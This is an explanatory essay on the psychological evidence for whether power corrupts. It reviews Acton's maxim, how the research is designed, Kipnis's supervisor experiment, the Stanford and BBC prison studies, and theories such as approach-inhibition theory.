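# Does Power Corrupt the People Who Hold It? The Psychological Evidence

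## What would it mean for power to corrupt, and how can it be tested?

Power corrupts if gaining control over others makes people more likely to abuse that control for their own benefit. This worry is at least as old as Plato, who wanted to keep out of office anyone whom power would tempt into serving themselves (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015, *Interpersonal Power*). Since the early 1970s, psychologists, and later economists and management researchers, have tested the claim by giving people power in experiments, reminding them of power they once had, and studying people who hold it in ordinary life. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 813 separate samples and 269,534 participants. Its outcomes include mood, attention and uninhibited behaviour, so only part of the data bears on corruption.

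### Acton's letter

The familiar wording comes from a quarrel between two historians. Lord Acton, an English Catholic and a Liberal, had reviewed two volumes of the *History of the Papacy* by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. In his covering letter, extracted in *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*, Acton called the review "the work of an enemy". Creighton disliked historians who looked down on people in authority with moral certainty. Acton thought Creighton had excused the medieval popes by describing them as tolerant and passing over the torture and execution of heretics.

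In the letter of 5 April 1887 that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton explained his disagreement with Creighton. He refused to judge popes and kings more gently than other people. He argued that if historians presume anything, they should presume against the holders of power, and more strongly the more power they held, because historians have to hold to account those whom no court could reach. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

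Acton's claim that power "tends to" corrupt is about likelihood, so a single honest or murderous king can't settle it. Evidence for it would be a higher rate of corruption among people with power than among similar people without it. If Acton was right to presume more wrongdoing as power increases, that rate should also rise with the amount of power. He says without qualification that absolute power corrupts, but experiments can't test this directly because no laboratory can give people absolute power.

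Acton was giving a rule for assigning blame, but the later historian Herbert Butterfield, in a criticism reproduced by the online library Eliohs, noticed that the maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one. If office corrupts whoever holds it, some of the fault lies with the office. Acton's letter also gives two explanations of why powerful men are bad. He wrote that great men are almost always bad men even when they have only influence and no authority, which implies that the badness comes before the office, and he added that authority then brings a corruption of its own. Creighton, replying four days later, offered a third explanation, in which ordinary people meet unusual temptations. He saw the popes as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power".

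### Power, status and corruption

Researchers have never agreed on what power is. Sturm and Antonakis collected more than twenty definitions, from the sociologist Max Weber's onward, and then proposed their own. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others who cannot do the same in return. Discretion is room to choose, and the means may be money, punishment, expertise or charisma. Social psychologists more often follow Magee and Galinsky's *Social Hierarchy* (2008), which defines power as asymmetric control over resources that people value. A supervisor who decides on a technician's promotion has power over the technician, but less if the supervisor cannot manage without what the technician knows. Because people must value the resource, a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the staff who want one.

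Sturm and Antonakis consider the resource definition too narrow, since a charismatic leader can influence followers without controlling anything they need. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, replied that such a leader can persuade people but cannot compel someone who refuses, unless that person wants something the leader controls, even if only approval. Tost's argument seems stronger. The dispute hardly matters for the experiments, because researchers usually give people power by handing them control of other people's money, tasks or prizes, which satisfies both definitions.

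How powerful a person feels, which psychologists call the sense of power, can differ from how much power the person has. Tost cites research on people who feel powerless despite being in powerful positions, and an experiment in which giving people control affected their behaviour differently from making them feel powerful.

Status is the respect a person receives from others. Power often brings status, and organisations often give budgets to people they respect, but each can exist without the other. A respected senior scientist may have no say over anyone's salary, and a permit official may have power over applicants who despise him. Researchers who confuse power with status may miss an effect altogether. Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen, whose work Sturm and Antonakis review, found that status was associated with treating other people more fairly and power with treating them less fairly.

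For Sturm and Antonakis, corruption involves breaking social norms to serve oneself at the expense of the common good. A reasonable addition is that the power holder would otherwise accept the norm, or at least apply it to everyone else. Rudeness alone does not make a boss corrupt by this definition, and neither does greed that stays within the rules.

The definition also leaves out much of what Acton had in mind. His main example was the Inquisition, and a pope who had heretics killed to protect the Church's authority did not necessarily gain anything personally. Creighton argued that wrongdoing on behalf of an institution is still wrongdoing but is "not quite the same", partly because it troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less. An experiment in which participants can only steal money for themselves cannot detect that kind of abuse.

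### Four explanations of a false expense claim

Suppose that a few months after a promotion, a manager begins claiming expenses for client dinners that never took place. The manager is dishonest, but the firm does not yet know whether the promotion had anything to do with it.

Most people who quote Acton have transformation in mind: authority changed the manager, who now feels entitled to the money or has stopped thinking about who pays. Under selection, the manager was always inclined to cheat, and the same ruthlessness helped to win the promotion. Under disclosure, the manager already wanted the money as a junior but feared the boss, and the promotion led to the cheating by removing that fear. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the W. P. Carey School of Business's summary of the meta-analysis, describes power as an amplifier of traits that leaders already have, which is a version of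 this view. Opportunity requires neither a change in the person nor an unusual person, because it attributes the cheating to access to an expense account, which juniors at this firm don't have.

| Explanation | What happened to the manager | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Authority changed the manager's motives, perception or judgement | The firm promotes by lot, and promoted staff cheat more than the rest when both have the same chances, including staff with no earlier inclination to cheat |
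| Selection | An existing inclination to cheat went with qualities that won the promotion | Staff who later rise already cheat more as juniors, and promotion by lot makes no difference |
| Disclosure | Promotion removed a restraint on an existing motive | Promotion by lot raises cheating, but only among staff who showed the inclination beforehand |
| Opportunity | Promotion brought an expense account | Juniors with the same account and the same checks cheat just as often |

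Promoting staff by lot rules out selection as an explanation, because character doesn't affect who gets power. Researchers would also have to measure the staff's character before the draw to tell whether power changed people or revealed traits they already had. To separate the effect of power from that of opportunity, they would have to give the staff who weren't promoted the same opportunities for misconduct, such as expense accounts.

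Several of the explanations may be true at once. Acton, for example, believed in both selection and transformation. But they call for different remedies. Better screening of candidates would help against selection but not against a job that corrupts honest people. Tighter auditing would help in most cases, but it matters most if opportunity is the only cause. Kim and Guinote (2021) also point out in *Cheating at the Top* that the misdeeds of powerful people may be more noticeable because these people have so much more influence. In that case, managers may cheat no more than anyone else.

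### Reminding people of power

Firms do not promote people at random, so researchers use substitutes. The cheapest is the recall prime, in which some participants write about a time when they had power over somebody. Others write about a time when somebody had power over them, or about what they did yesterday. Everyone then does the same task, which may offer a chance to behave selfishly. Role-play works similarly, but participants act as a supervisor or an employee, or imagine being one.

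Researchers assign the essays at random, so the groups should not differ beforehand in honesty or ambition, which removes selection as an explanation for any later difference in behavior. But the essay gives participants no actual power and at best changes how powerful they feel for a few minutes.

Writing about power may also reveal what the study is about. Sturm and Antonakis ask readers to compare two participants. Subject A has written about having power over another person, Subject B has written about yesterday, and both then face the same hypothetical decision about using power. Subject A can guess the study's purpose and may act as powerful people are supposed to act, while Subject B has no such clue. If A chooses more selfishly, the cause may be power or the guess. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants produce a result because they work out what the experimenter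 expects. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the same task that is meant to make participants feel powerful also gives them the hint.

The usual checks do not help much either. Researchers often count mentions of power in the essays, but Sturm and Antonakis point out that this shows only that participants wrote what they were told to write. This argument is based on the design of the task, and researchers still have to measure how much participants' guesses about the study's purpose change their behaviour.

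### Giving people power over others

Sturm and Antonakis prefer an alternative from experimental economics called the dictator game. The experimenter randomly picks one player to divide a sum of money with a passive player, who must accept the division. The instructions never use the word "dictator". The experimenter can vary power by changing how many passive players the decision affects or which divisions the decider may choose, and can offer an option that enriches the decider but destroys value for everyone else. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues used this design in their experiments on leaders.

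Here the power and the money are real, and a player who sees only one version of the game has little basis for guessing what the study is testing. If players first learn what most people consider a proper division, a decider who takes more than that is knowingly breaking a norm, which comes close to corruption as defined above.

The method has weaknesses. The sums are usually small because research budgets are limited, and participants hold power for only an hour or so among strangers, not for ten years in office among flatterers. An experimenter who gives powerful players more ways to take money increases their opportunity along with their power. If they take more, the result could equally reflect temptation, as with Creighton's popes, or transformation.

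### Observing people who already have it

Studies of managers, officials and elected politicians examine power that is large, lasting and familiar to its holder. Their weakness is selection, because, as Sturm and Antonakis note, people who are easily corrupted may seek power as a means to an end. If a survey finds more dishonesty among managers, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether the job made them dishonest or they were dishonest before they got it. To separate these possibilities, researchers can look for cases in which something close to chance decided who got the post, or they can measure the suspected trait and adjust for it statistically.

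Kim and Guinote asked 179 employees in Europe to throw a virtual die five times and report the total. Anyone who reported at least 14 would get access to a well-paid further study. The die was fixed to total 12, so the 63 people who reported 14 or more were lying. Employees with authority at work lied more often and scored higher on trait dominance, the tendency to get one's own way forcefully. When the analysis included both authority and dominance, dominance predicted lying, but authority was no longer a statistically significant predictor at the usual threshold. A larger survey on breaches of Covid-19 lockdown rules had the same result. Kim and Guinote concluded that dominant people rise to positions of authority and are already dishonest when they get there.

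That conclusion is stronger than the estimates justify. Controlling for dominance reduced the estimate for authority only from 0.36 to 0.30 in the die study, and from 0.12 to 0.10 in the lockdown survey. A drop of about a sixth can make a result lose statistical significance even if dominance explains little of it. Authority may also make people more dominant.

Kim and Guinote ran an experiment to address the latter problem. They measured dominance in 141 students, waited a week, and then randomly assigned half of them to be managers, whose evaluations would determine the size of an assistant's prize. The managers were no more willing than the assistants to excuse dishonest shortcuts, and if anything were less willing. This is better evidence against transformation than either survey, although it measured attitudes, not cheating. In a further experiment with 178 adults, a recall prime had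 no detectable effect on cheating on puzzles for a bonus of at most 50 pence.

### Reading the numbers

To compare results like these, researchers use an effect size, often written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. In the lockdown survey, people with authority at work broke more rules than other employees by *d* = 0.19. This means that if one person were chosen at random from each group, the one with authority would have broken more rules about 55% of the time. At *d* = 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, the figure would be about 71%.

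Each of these estimates comes from a limited sample, so researchers report it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 studies. For the lockdown survey, the interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.37. For cheating in the recall experiment, *d* is about 0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.13 to 0.46. That interval includes zero, so the experiment did not show that recalling power makes people cheat. But it also includes the survey's estimate of 0.19, so the experiment did not rule out an effect that large.

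Larger samples narrow the confidence interval. Researchers can also run a direct replication, which repeats a study with the same method to see whether the result recurs. If it doesn't recur in a larger sample, the original result was quite possibly due to chance. A successful replication is harder to interpret, because repeating a recall prime also repeats any hints it gives about how participants are expected to behave, so a demand effect can replicate too.

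## What did the first experiments on people given power find?

The two best-known early experiments gave power to students who had done nothing to win it. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his students at Stanford University set up a mock prison in a basement. A year later the psychologist David Kipnis published *Does Power Corrupt?*, which described a small office simulation. Kipnis's study is far less famous, but its design was better because he compared supervisors who had power with supervisors who did the same job without it.

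### Kipnis's managers

Kipnis asked 28 students to manage workers they could not see. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, describes the managers as business students in one place and MBA students in another, while other accounts call them undergraduates. Who they were does not affect the comparison between managers with and without power, since both groups came from the same pool, but it may limit how far the results apply to other people. MacLellan cites a 1973 study in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others.

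Half of the student managers could raise or cut workers' pay, transfer workers or fire them. The other half could only use persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so all the managers supervised the same performance.

The managers with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them, or 16%. The other managers used persuasion every time. When Kipnis later asked all the managers about the workers' abilities, their value to the company, and whether they deserved to be rehired or promoted, those with powers gave lower ratings. Managers without powers were also almost three times as likely to attribute the work to the workers' own motivation, whereas managers with powers tended to attribute it to something external, such as the pay they controlled.

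Kipnis also asked whether the managers would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke. Among managers who could use only persuasion, 79% said yes, compared with 35% of those with powers. Later papers, including *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, cite the experiment as evidence that power makes people less willing to maintain close relationships. One question about having a drink with a stranger is weak evidence for that claim. Each group also had only 14 managers, so the percentages represent about eleven people in one group and five in the other. If power made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance in about one study in twenty.

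### The metamorphic effects of power

In *The Powerholders* (1976), Kipnis built these results into a theory of how power changes its holder, which he called the metamorphic effects of power. In this theory, a manager who has strong means of influence uses them. When the workers comply, the manager takes the credit, believing that the orders and pay produced the work. The workers seem to have acted only because they were made to, so the manager comes to see them as less able and less deserving, and then prefers to keep away from them.

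This is an unusually specific transformation explanation, in which the change comes from using power successfully and not merely from having it. A manager who could dismiss people but always reasoned with them should therefore change much less.

In 1972, Kipnis measured each step in the sequence, from the tactics to the credit, the ratings and the wish for distance, but he had much less evidence that one step led to the next. MacLellan reports one such connection. Managers with powers who tried more often to influence their workers also thought less of them. This fits the sequence, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that managers who thought poorly of their workers early on kept pressing them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to give all managers the same powers, randomly assign some to use them and others to hold back, and compare their opinions of the workers.

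Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between the two groups, which does not fit the popular idea that power makes people think more highly of themselves. The managers with powers did, however, think less of their workers. MacLellan notes that later researchers did find higher self-esteem among people with more power.

### Corruption, or just doing the job?

The most quoted result, the 16% figure, is weak evidence of corruption. Managers without powers could not offer anyone a raise, so they had to rely on persuasion. The others had management tools and a duty to keep output up, and they used the tools. Some of those tools, such as raises, benefit the worker. People in ordinary jobs also choose tactics according to whom they are dealing with. In a 1980 study that MacLellan describes, Kipnis and two colleagues found that people relied on rational argument most with superiors, less with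 co-workers and least with subordinates.

Kipnis's managers were not corrupt in the sense defined earlier, because they took nothing for themselves and broke no rule. But he gave them no chance to steal from the workers or pass their own work on to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

The managers' ratings of workers and their refusals to have coffee with them are harder to explain as part of the job, but some have innocent explanations. A manager who has just offered a worker more money cannot know whether the worker then tried harder for the money or out of interest, but can sensibly guess that it was for the money. A worker who needs a pay rise to produce the same output is worth less to the company than one who doesn't. A manager who may have to dismiss someone has a good reason not to socialise with that person. Powerful people may not always prefer distance,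 since MacLellan cites research in which they were more likely to approach subordinates who were useful to them.

None of this explains why managers with powers rated the workers' abilities lower when the output was identical. In a real firm, that misjudgement could keep someone from being promoted. This is the closest Kipnis's results come to showing harm done by power, although the managers seem to have gained nothing by being unfair.

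### A repeat with seven managers

MacLellan, then an undergraduate at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, could find no replication of Kipnis's experiment, and none of the specialists on power and organisations he wrote to knew of one. So he ran a pilot study for his honours thesis.

He recruited four MBA students and three students of international development. Each sat alone at a computer and supervised two people who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in another room. As in Kipnis's study, the workers were invented and their output was fixed. After each of the first two rounds, the supervisor emailed both workers to motivate them, for a total of 28 emails across the study. Four of the supervisors could raise a worker's pay by two dollars, threaten to cut it by two dollars, or fire the worker. The other three had no such powers.

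MacLellan concluded that hardly anyone used power. Only one of the 16 emails from supervisors with powers threatened punishment, as did one of the 12 from supervisors without them. He contrasted this with the 84% of attempts in which Kipnis's managers had used their powers, and suggested that management norms had changed in forty years.

The two figures measure different things because MacLellan counted only threats, whereas the powers in Kipnis's study included pay rises. All four of MacLellan's supervisors with powers offered their workers the two-dollar raise. If he had counted those offers, he would have reported that every supervisor with power used it, which is close to what Kipnis found. The pilot suggests that people given both rewards and punishments may prefer to use rewards.

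Even that is uncertain with so few people. One of the four supervisors with powers made a threat, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 81%. MacLellan found no clear differences in how the two groups rated their workers, but with groups of four and three, only a very large difference would have shown up. Three of the seven also openly doubted that the workers existed. MacLellan presented the study as a test of whether a larger one would be feasible, and found that a ten-dollar gift card was not enough to attract volunteers for an hour's work.

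### The Stanford prison experiment

Zimbardo's prison experiment is the best known. *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, 1972) reports that 75 men answered a newspaper advertisement for a study of "prison life" that paid $15 a day. The experimenters chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Eleven guards and ten prisoners took part. The guards worked eight-hour shifts, wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, and carried batons that they were not allowed to use on anyone. The prisoners wore numbered smocks and stayed day and night.

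The guards soon began treating meals, sleep and toilet visits as privileges that prisoners had to earn. Roll calls grew from ten minutes to several hours. In the filmed scenes, guards made 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults. One guard wrote afterwards that "power can be a great pleasure". The experimenters released five prisoners early, four after severe distress and one with a stress-related rash, and ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks.

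Haney and colleagues concluded that the situation caused the cruelty. They had chosen normal young men, and personality tests taken beforehand did not predict which guards would become harsh. They wrote that by the end, the guards' aggression came "simply as a 'natural' consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'".

Haney and colleagues' own observations do not support such a general claim. They judged that at least a third of the guards, or four or more of the eleven, had become far more aggressive than one would expect in a simulation. Other guards were strict but fair, and a few hardly used their power. Haney and colleagues also acknowledged that the filming favoured dramatic moments, so the counts of threats and insults do not show how a typical hour went.

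The bigger problem is that Zimbardo's team could compare the guards only with the prisoners. Prisoners could not cancel anyone's meals or lock anyone in a cupboard, so opportunity alone could explain why guards did such things more often. Kipnis had included supervisors without powers, but Zimbardo's study had no guards who lacked powers or who held the same powers under different rules.

The volunteers may also have been unusual. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes 2007 research in which people who answered an advertisement for a study of "prison life" scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. Random assignment would have spread such people evenly between guards and prisoners. But if the pool contained more of them than usual, power may have let a few guards act on inclinations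 they already had.

### What the experimenters told the guards

Haney and colleagues wrote that neither group received any training for its role and that they deliberately gave the guards only minimal guidelines. If the experimenters instead asked for harshness, the guards' conduct is evidence of how people respond to requests as well as to power.

Zimbardo's briefing was more directive than the 1972 account suggests. He told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear, and a sense that the prisoners' lives were under arbitrary control. His remarks were public long before the recent controversy. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who had worked through the experiment's archive, reported in *American Psychologist* that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. He also reported that the experimenters had taken much of the regime from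 a mock prison that students had run a few months earlier.

The archive also holds an 18-minute recording of David Jaffe, the student who played the warden, talking to a reluctant guard named John Mark. In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* calls it perhaps the most revealing item in the collection. Jaffe told Mark that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'" and that the experiment depended on it. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019) based a paper on this conversation. Their summary for the public, *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* in Scientific American, argues that just giving people the role of guard did not make them cruel of their own accord.

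The coaching matters more because, according to the 1972 account, the guards generally believed that the prisoners were the ones being studied. A guard who thinks of himself as the researchers' assistant has good reason to give them the prison they seem to want. This would be a demand effect of the kind described earlier, except that the experimenters did not leave the guards to guess what they wanted.

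Zimbardo rejects the criticism in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, his reply to the critics of 2018. He accepts that his team asked the guards to be firm and active, but says that nobody told them to be brutal and that the rules banned physical force. He says that no guard behaved dominantly during the first two shifts, despite Jaffe's request, and that several became much tougher only after the prisoners rebelled on the second day. He also argues that if instructions had determined the guards' behaviour, they would all have behaved alike, whereas some stayed kind throughout.

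This last argument is fair, but it counts equally against Zimbardo's own conclusion, because the guards also all had the same power and did not behave alike.

His better evidence is what guards did when they thought the experimenters were not watching. Haney and colleagues reported that harassment was often worse on the way to the toilet, out of range of the recording equipment. One guard planned to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide this from the experimenters, whom he thought too soft. A guard who only wanted to please the researchers would not do that. The harshest guard, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne", is harder to classify. He later said that he had modelled his part on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*, but he went on to make prisoners simulate sodomy, which no one had asked him to do.

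So coaching probably helps to explain why the prison was harsh, but it does not fully explain the guards who went furthest. The experiment also does not show that power changed them, because it had no comparison group to separate the effect of power from the instructions, the uniforms, the rebellion and the characters of a handful of men. Zimbardo and Haney replied to Le Texier's 2019 article, and Le Texier responded in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020), but the two sides never settled the matter.

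### The BBC prison study

In December 2001 two British psychologists, Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, set up another institution with guards and prisoners, which the BBC filmed for television. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) reports that they screened 332 applicants and chose 15 men. They sorted the men into sets of three with similar scores on racism, authoritarianism and the wish for some groups to dominate others. They then picked one man from each set at random to be a guard, making five guards and ten prisoners.

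The guards had plenty of power. They held all the keys, could watch the cells, controlled snacks and cigarettes, and could put prisoners in isolation or on bread and water. Reicher and Haslam banned violence and asked the guards to keep the institution running smoothly, but gave them no guidance on how to do it.

Reicher and Haslam expected the guards to embrace their position and impose their authority, but several guards were uneasy about having power over the others, and they never agreed on how to use it. For the first three days, prisoners could hope for promotion to guard, and many behaved well to earn it. Once promotion was no longer possible, they began to organise. They overcame the guards, and everyone then agreed to live as a self-governing commune. The commune could not handle members who broke its rules. By the eighth and last day, some participants wanted to impose a much harsher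 regime, and the others were becoming more willing to let them.

Reicher and Haslam explain this through social identity. They argue that people act out a role only if they see the group as part of who they are, and that what they then do depends on the group's norms. They concluded that tyranny becomes acceptable when groups fail and people feel powerless, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from Stanford. The result is also more convincing because the guards' reluctance contradicted the researchers' prediction. But some of the men wanted a harsh regime at the end, which suggests that even when some people refuse to abuse power, others around them may be keen to have it.

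Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. In his 2018 statement he objected that the men wore microphones and knew their families and colleagues would watch them, and that the researchers kept interrupting with announcements and daily tests. Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, had already questioned whether research created for television was scientifically legitimate. The objection about the audience is serious, because a guard who expects millions of viewers is in effect accountable to them and may behave better than he would in private. Reicher and Haslam had also told the guards that they were chosen for being reliable and trustworthy, which could have encouraged them to behave that way.

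The two sides later resolved some of their differences. In a joint letter, *Dealing with toxic behaviour*, Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018) agreed with Reicher and Haslam that the BBC study was not a direct replication, and that both studies were "one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments". They also said they had no definitive evidence that any of the four had committed fraud. However many people took part, each study followed only one group of guards, who influenced one another throughout. Each study therefore shows one way such a group can behave, but not how often groups would behave that way.

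A 1979 experiment at the University of New South Wales supplies some of the missing comparison. Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams ran mock prisons under several regimes. One was modelled on medium-security prisons and resembled Zimbardo's. In another, they trained the guards to respect prisoners as individuals and include them in decisions, and both guards and prisoners behaved far less aggressively. Zimbardo cites the experiment as support because the researchers attributed hostility to the regime rather than to the participants' personalities. Reicher and Haslam cite it in support of their own view because it shows how much the guards' instructions matter. The two readings are compatible, and both count against the idea that putting someone in charge of prisoners is enough to make that person cruel.

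## How is power supposed to change a person?

Kipnis thought that managers changed because they used their powers and saw them work. Later theories usually assume that much less is needed. In *From power to action*, Galinsky (2003) adopted Kipnis's phrase "metamorphic effects" but assumed that most people have power at one time or another, and that the experience itself changes them. On this view, power can affect people without months of giving orders, so writing a short essay about having power might be enough.

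Approach-inhibition theory has guided most of the research since 2003, when Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set it out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* as twelve propositions and 29 narrower hypotheses.

### Approach and inhibition

The theory draws on the work of the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who proposed that people have two motivational systems, an approach system for pursuing rewards and an inhibition system for dealing with threats. The inhibition system interrupts what a person is doing and makes them watchful and uneasy.

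Keltner and colleagues argue that power makes the approach system more active and the inhibition system less active. Suppose a hospital promotes a deputy to head of department. The new head earns more, hears more praise and decides which projects go ahead, so more rewards are within reach. There are also fewer threats, because fewer colleagues can block or reprimand the head. With the balance between the two systems changed, the head feels better, notices opportunities before dangers, decides quickly and acts more freely on impulse. A porter in the same department has less to gain and more people to fear, and so has good reason to think before speaking.

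Ten of the twelve propositions come in pairs:

| | With more power | With less power |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | More positive emotion | More negative emotion |
| Attention | More sensitive to rewards | More sensitive to threats and punishment |
| View of people | Others are a means to one's own ends | Oneself is a means to others' ends |
| Judgement | Quick and automatic | Slow and deliberate |
| Action | Pursuing rewards | Holding back |

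The other two propositions concern only the powerful. Keltner and colleagues expect powerful people to behave more consistently from one situation to the next, because their own traits guide them more than other people's wishes do, and to behave inappropriately more often. This last proposition comes closest to corruption, but much of the evidence for it is about manners. Powerful people take second helpings more readily, eat more messily, and flirt, tease and interrupt more freely.

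In the best-known example, Keltner's team put one member of a group of three in charge and watched who took the fourth cookie from a plate. In PBS's *The science behind why power corrupts*, Keltner says that the person in charge took it about two-thirds of the time, twice the rate expected if power made no difference. He adds that this person "unconsciously feels entitled" to more, but a video of someone eating can't show that. The leader may have felt entitled, which would be transformation, or all three may have wanted the cookie and only the leader was unafraid of looking greedy, which would be disclosure. The theory allows for both, since it includes extra rewards as well as fewer restraints.

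Some of the evidence on judgement is also hard to interpret. Keltner and colleagues cite a study of US Supreme Court opinions in which justices writing for a minority used more complex reasoning than those writing for a unanimous court. They attribute this to the minority's weaker position. But justices are more likely to agree when a case is easy, and an easy case needs a simpler opinion.

### When power should matter less

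Keltner and colleagues expect weaker effects when power holders have to justify their decisions, might lose their position, or have a personality or culture that makes them less inclined to dominate. The first two conditions follow from the mechanism. A department head who answers to a strict board, or who might soon lose the job, still faces threats and so stays alert to them.

*Leader power and self-serving behavior*, which reports three studies, supports the prediction about accountability. Powerful leaders served themselves less when they were accountable for what they did. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power, as one would expect if they already have enough reasons to be careful.

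Subordinates can partly restrain their leaders. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) argues that leaders depend on subordinates' goodwill more than it appears, because subordinates can form alliances. Gossip about a selfish leader damages the leader's reputation and so weakens their hold on the group. This complicates the original theory, which assumes that powerful people face fewer threats. Many do, but a party chairman surrounded by rivals may have more to fear than a junior official with a secure post.

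The theory is also less helpful about what frightened rulers do. It predicts that they will be more vigilant and cautious, but caution may lead a ruler who fears a coup to have the likeliest plotters arrested.

### Why disinhibition can make people generous

People hold back from good actions as well as bad ones. A passer-by may want to help a stranger who has collapsed but worry about doing it wrong, and an employee may want to defend a colleague but fear the boss. If power weakens such worries, it should make people who are inclined to be kind act more kindly.

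Galinsky's three experiments fit this idea. In one, participants who had been in charge during a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. In another, people who had written about having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan. The third used a social dilemma, a game in which each player's choice affects the whole group. Participants who had recalled having power were more likely to act, whether acting helped the other players or hurt them. The last two experiments relied on the recall prime, with the weaknesses already described, but the third still illustrates what the theory means by disinhibition, a greater tendency to act that can be generous or not depending on the game.

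*Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, a review of two decades of research, describes three ways that power removes restraints. Power makes failure seem less likely and less painful, makes other people's thoughts and feelings less noticeable, and reduces distractions from the goal. "Releasing the brakes" therefore covers two of the explanations that researchers most need to keep apart, because losing the fear of failure fits disclosure, while noticing other people less is a change in perception and so fits transformation.

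Whether power makes people more generous is unclear. Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that powerful people are more likely to help others. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked at helpful acts that don't raise the helper's standing and found that power encouraged them more than status did. But *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), a meta-analysis of temporary power, found almost no average effect. In one analysis of 105 results, which adjusted for the share of women in each sample, the difference was −0.09 on a scale almost identical to *d*, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10. An average near zero could mean that power doesn't affect generosity, or that it makes some people more generous and others less so, as the theory would allow.

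People can also hold back because they have more power than someone else. *Actor and partner power are distinct* separates a person's own power from the power of the person they are dealing with, which most experiments change together. People with little power of their own held back more, as approach-inhibition theory predicts. In close relationships, however, people also held back more when their partner had little power, apparently to protect the partner. The researchers had not expected this result, which suggests that someone who cares about a vulnerable person may become more careful with them, where a simple reading of the theory would predict less restraint.

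### Three other accounts

Other psychologists base their explanations on how power affects attention, closeness or goals. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes an experiment that is useful for comparing these explanations. Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret asked people to assess internship applicants. They told some assessors that their decisions would count for 30% of the final outcome, and others that their decisions would not count at all.

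Fiske argued in 1993 that people pay close attention to those they depend on, because they need to predict what those people will do. An assessor with power over internship applicants doesn't need anything from them, and may also be too busy or too domineering to look at each one properly, so by this theory the assessor should fall back on stereotypes. The theory also implies a remedy. If the assessor's bonus depends on how well the chosen intern performs, the assessor should start reading the applications closely.

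Joe Magee and Pamela Smith's social distance theory, published in 2013, also begins with dependence. The assessor needs the applicants less than they need the assessor, and so feels more distant from them than they do from the assessor. This distance then makes the assessor think more abstractly. Guinote attributes this step to earlier work by Smith and Yaacov Trope, who argued that powerful people see the gist of things and pass over the details. The assessor would think about "leadership potential" where a less powerful person might notice that one applicant had run a food bank. Unlike Fiske's account, the theory predicts that power changes how people think about plans and objects as well as other people.

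In Guinote's account, power strengthens the pursuit of whatever goal matters most at the moment and helps people ignore the rest. She therefore expects assessors who want to find the best intern to read the applications more carefully than people without power would, and those who only want to finish by lunchtime to skim them.

Guinote agrees with Keltner and colleagues that power activates the approach system, but she connects this mainly with wanting and pursuing goals, rather than with good moods or a taste for rewards. She also argues that goals connected with a person's role or character usually take priority over food, sex and other pleasures. If powerful people had a dull but important task and a plate of cookies in front of them, Guinote would expect them to do the task, while Keltner and colleagues would expect them to reach for the cookies. A researcher interviewed in ETH Board's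 *Power is not intrinsically good or bad* agrees with Guinote about self-control, reporting that people who feel powerful control their thoughts and behaviour better than people who feel powerless.

The theories point to different kinds of abuse. Keltner's fits a boss who gropes an employee on impulse, whereas Guinote's could also fit an embezzler who spends years covering the trail. Fiske's points to unfair judgements of individuals. Magee and Smith's points to indifference, such as that of an executive who closes a factory without thinking much about the people in it, although social distance might also protect against favouritism. Safeguards against impulsive misconduct, such as a cooling-off period before a decision, would do little to stop the embezzler.

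These accounts can all be partly right. Studies of how well powerful people understand others are especially relevant to Fiske's account and to Magee and Smith's.

### Sabey's meta-analysis

Tyler Sabey, Shanklin, Colquitt and Baer tested Keltner's propositions against two decades of research in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, an October 2025 meta-analysis of 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples. They conclude that the evidence supports the theory well. People with more power tended to pay more attention to rewards and less to threats, feel more positive and less negative emotion, and rely more on automatic and less on controlled thinking. They also tended to act with less inhibition, for example by staying silent less often.

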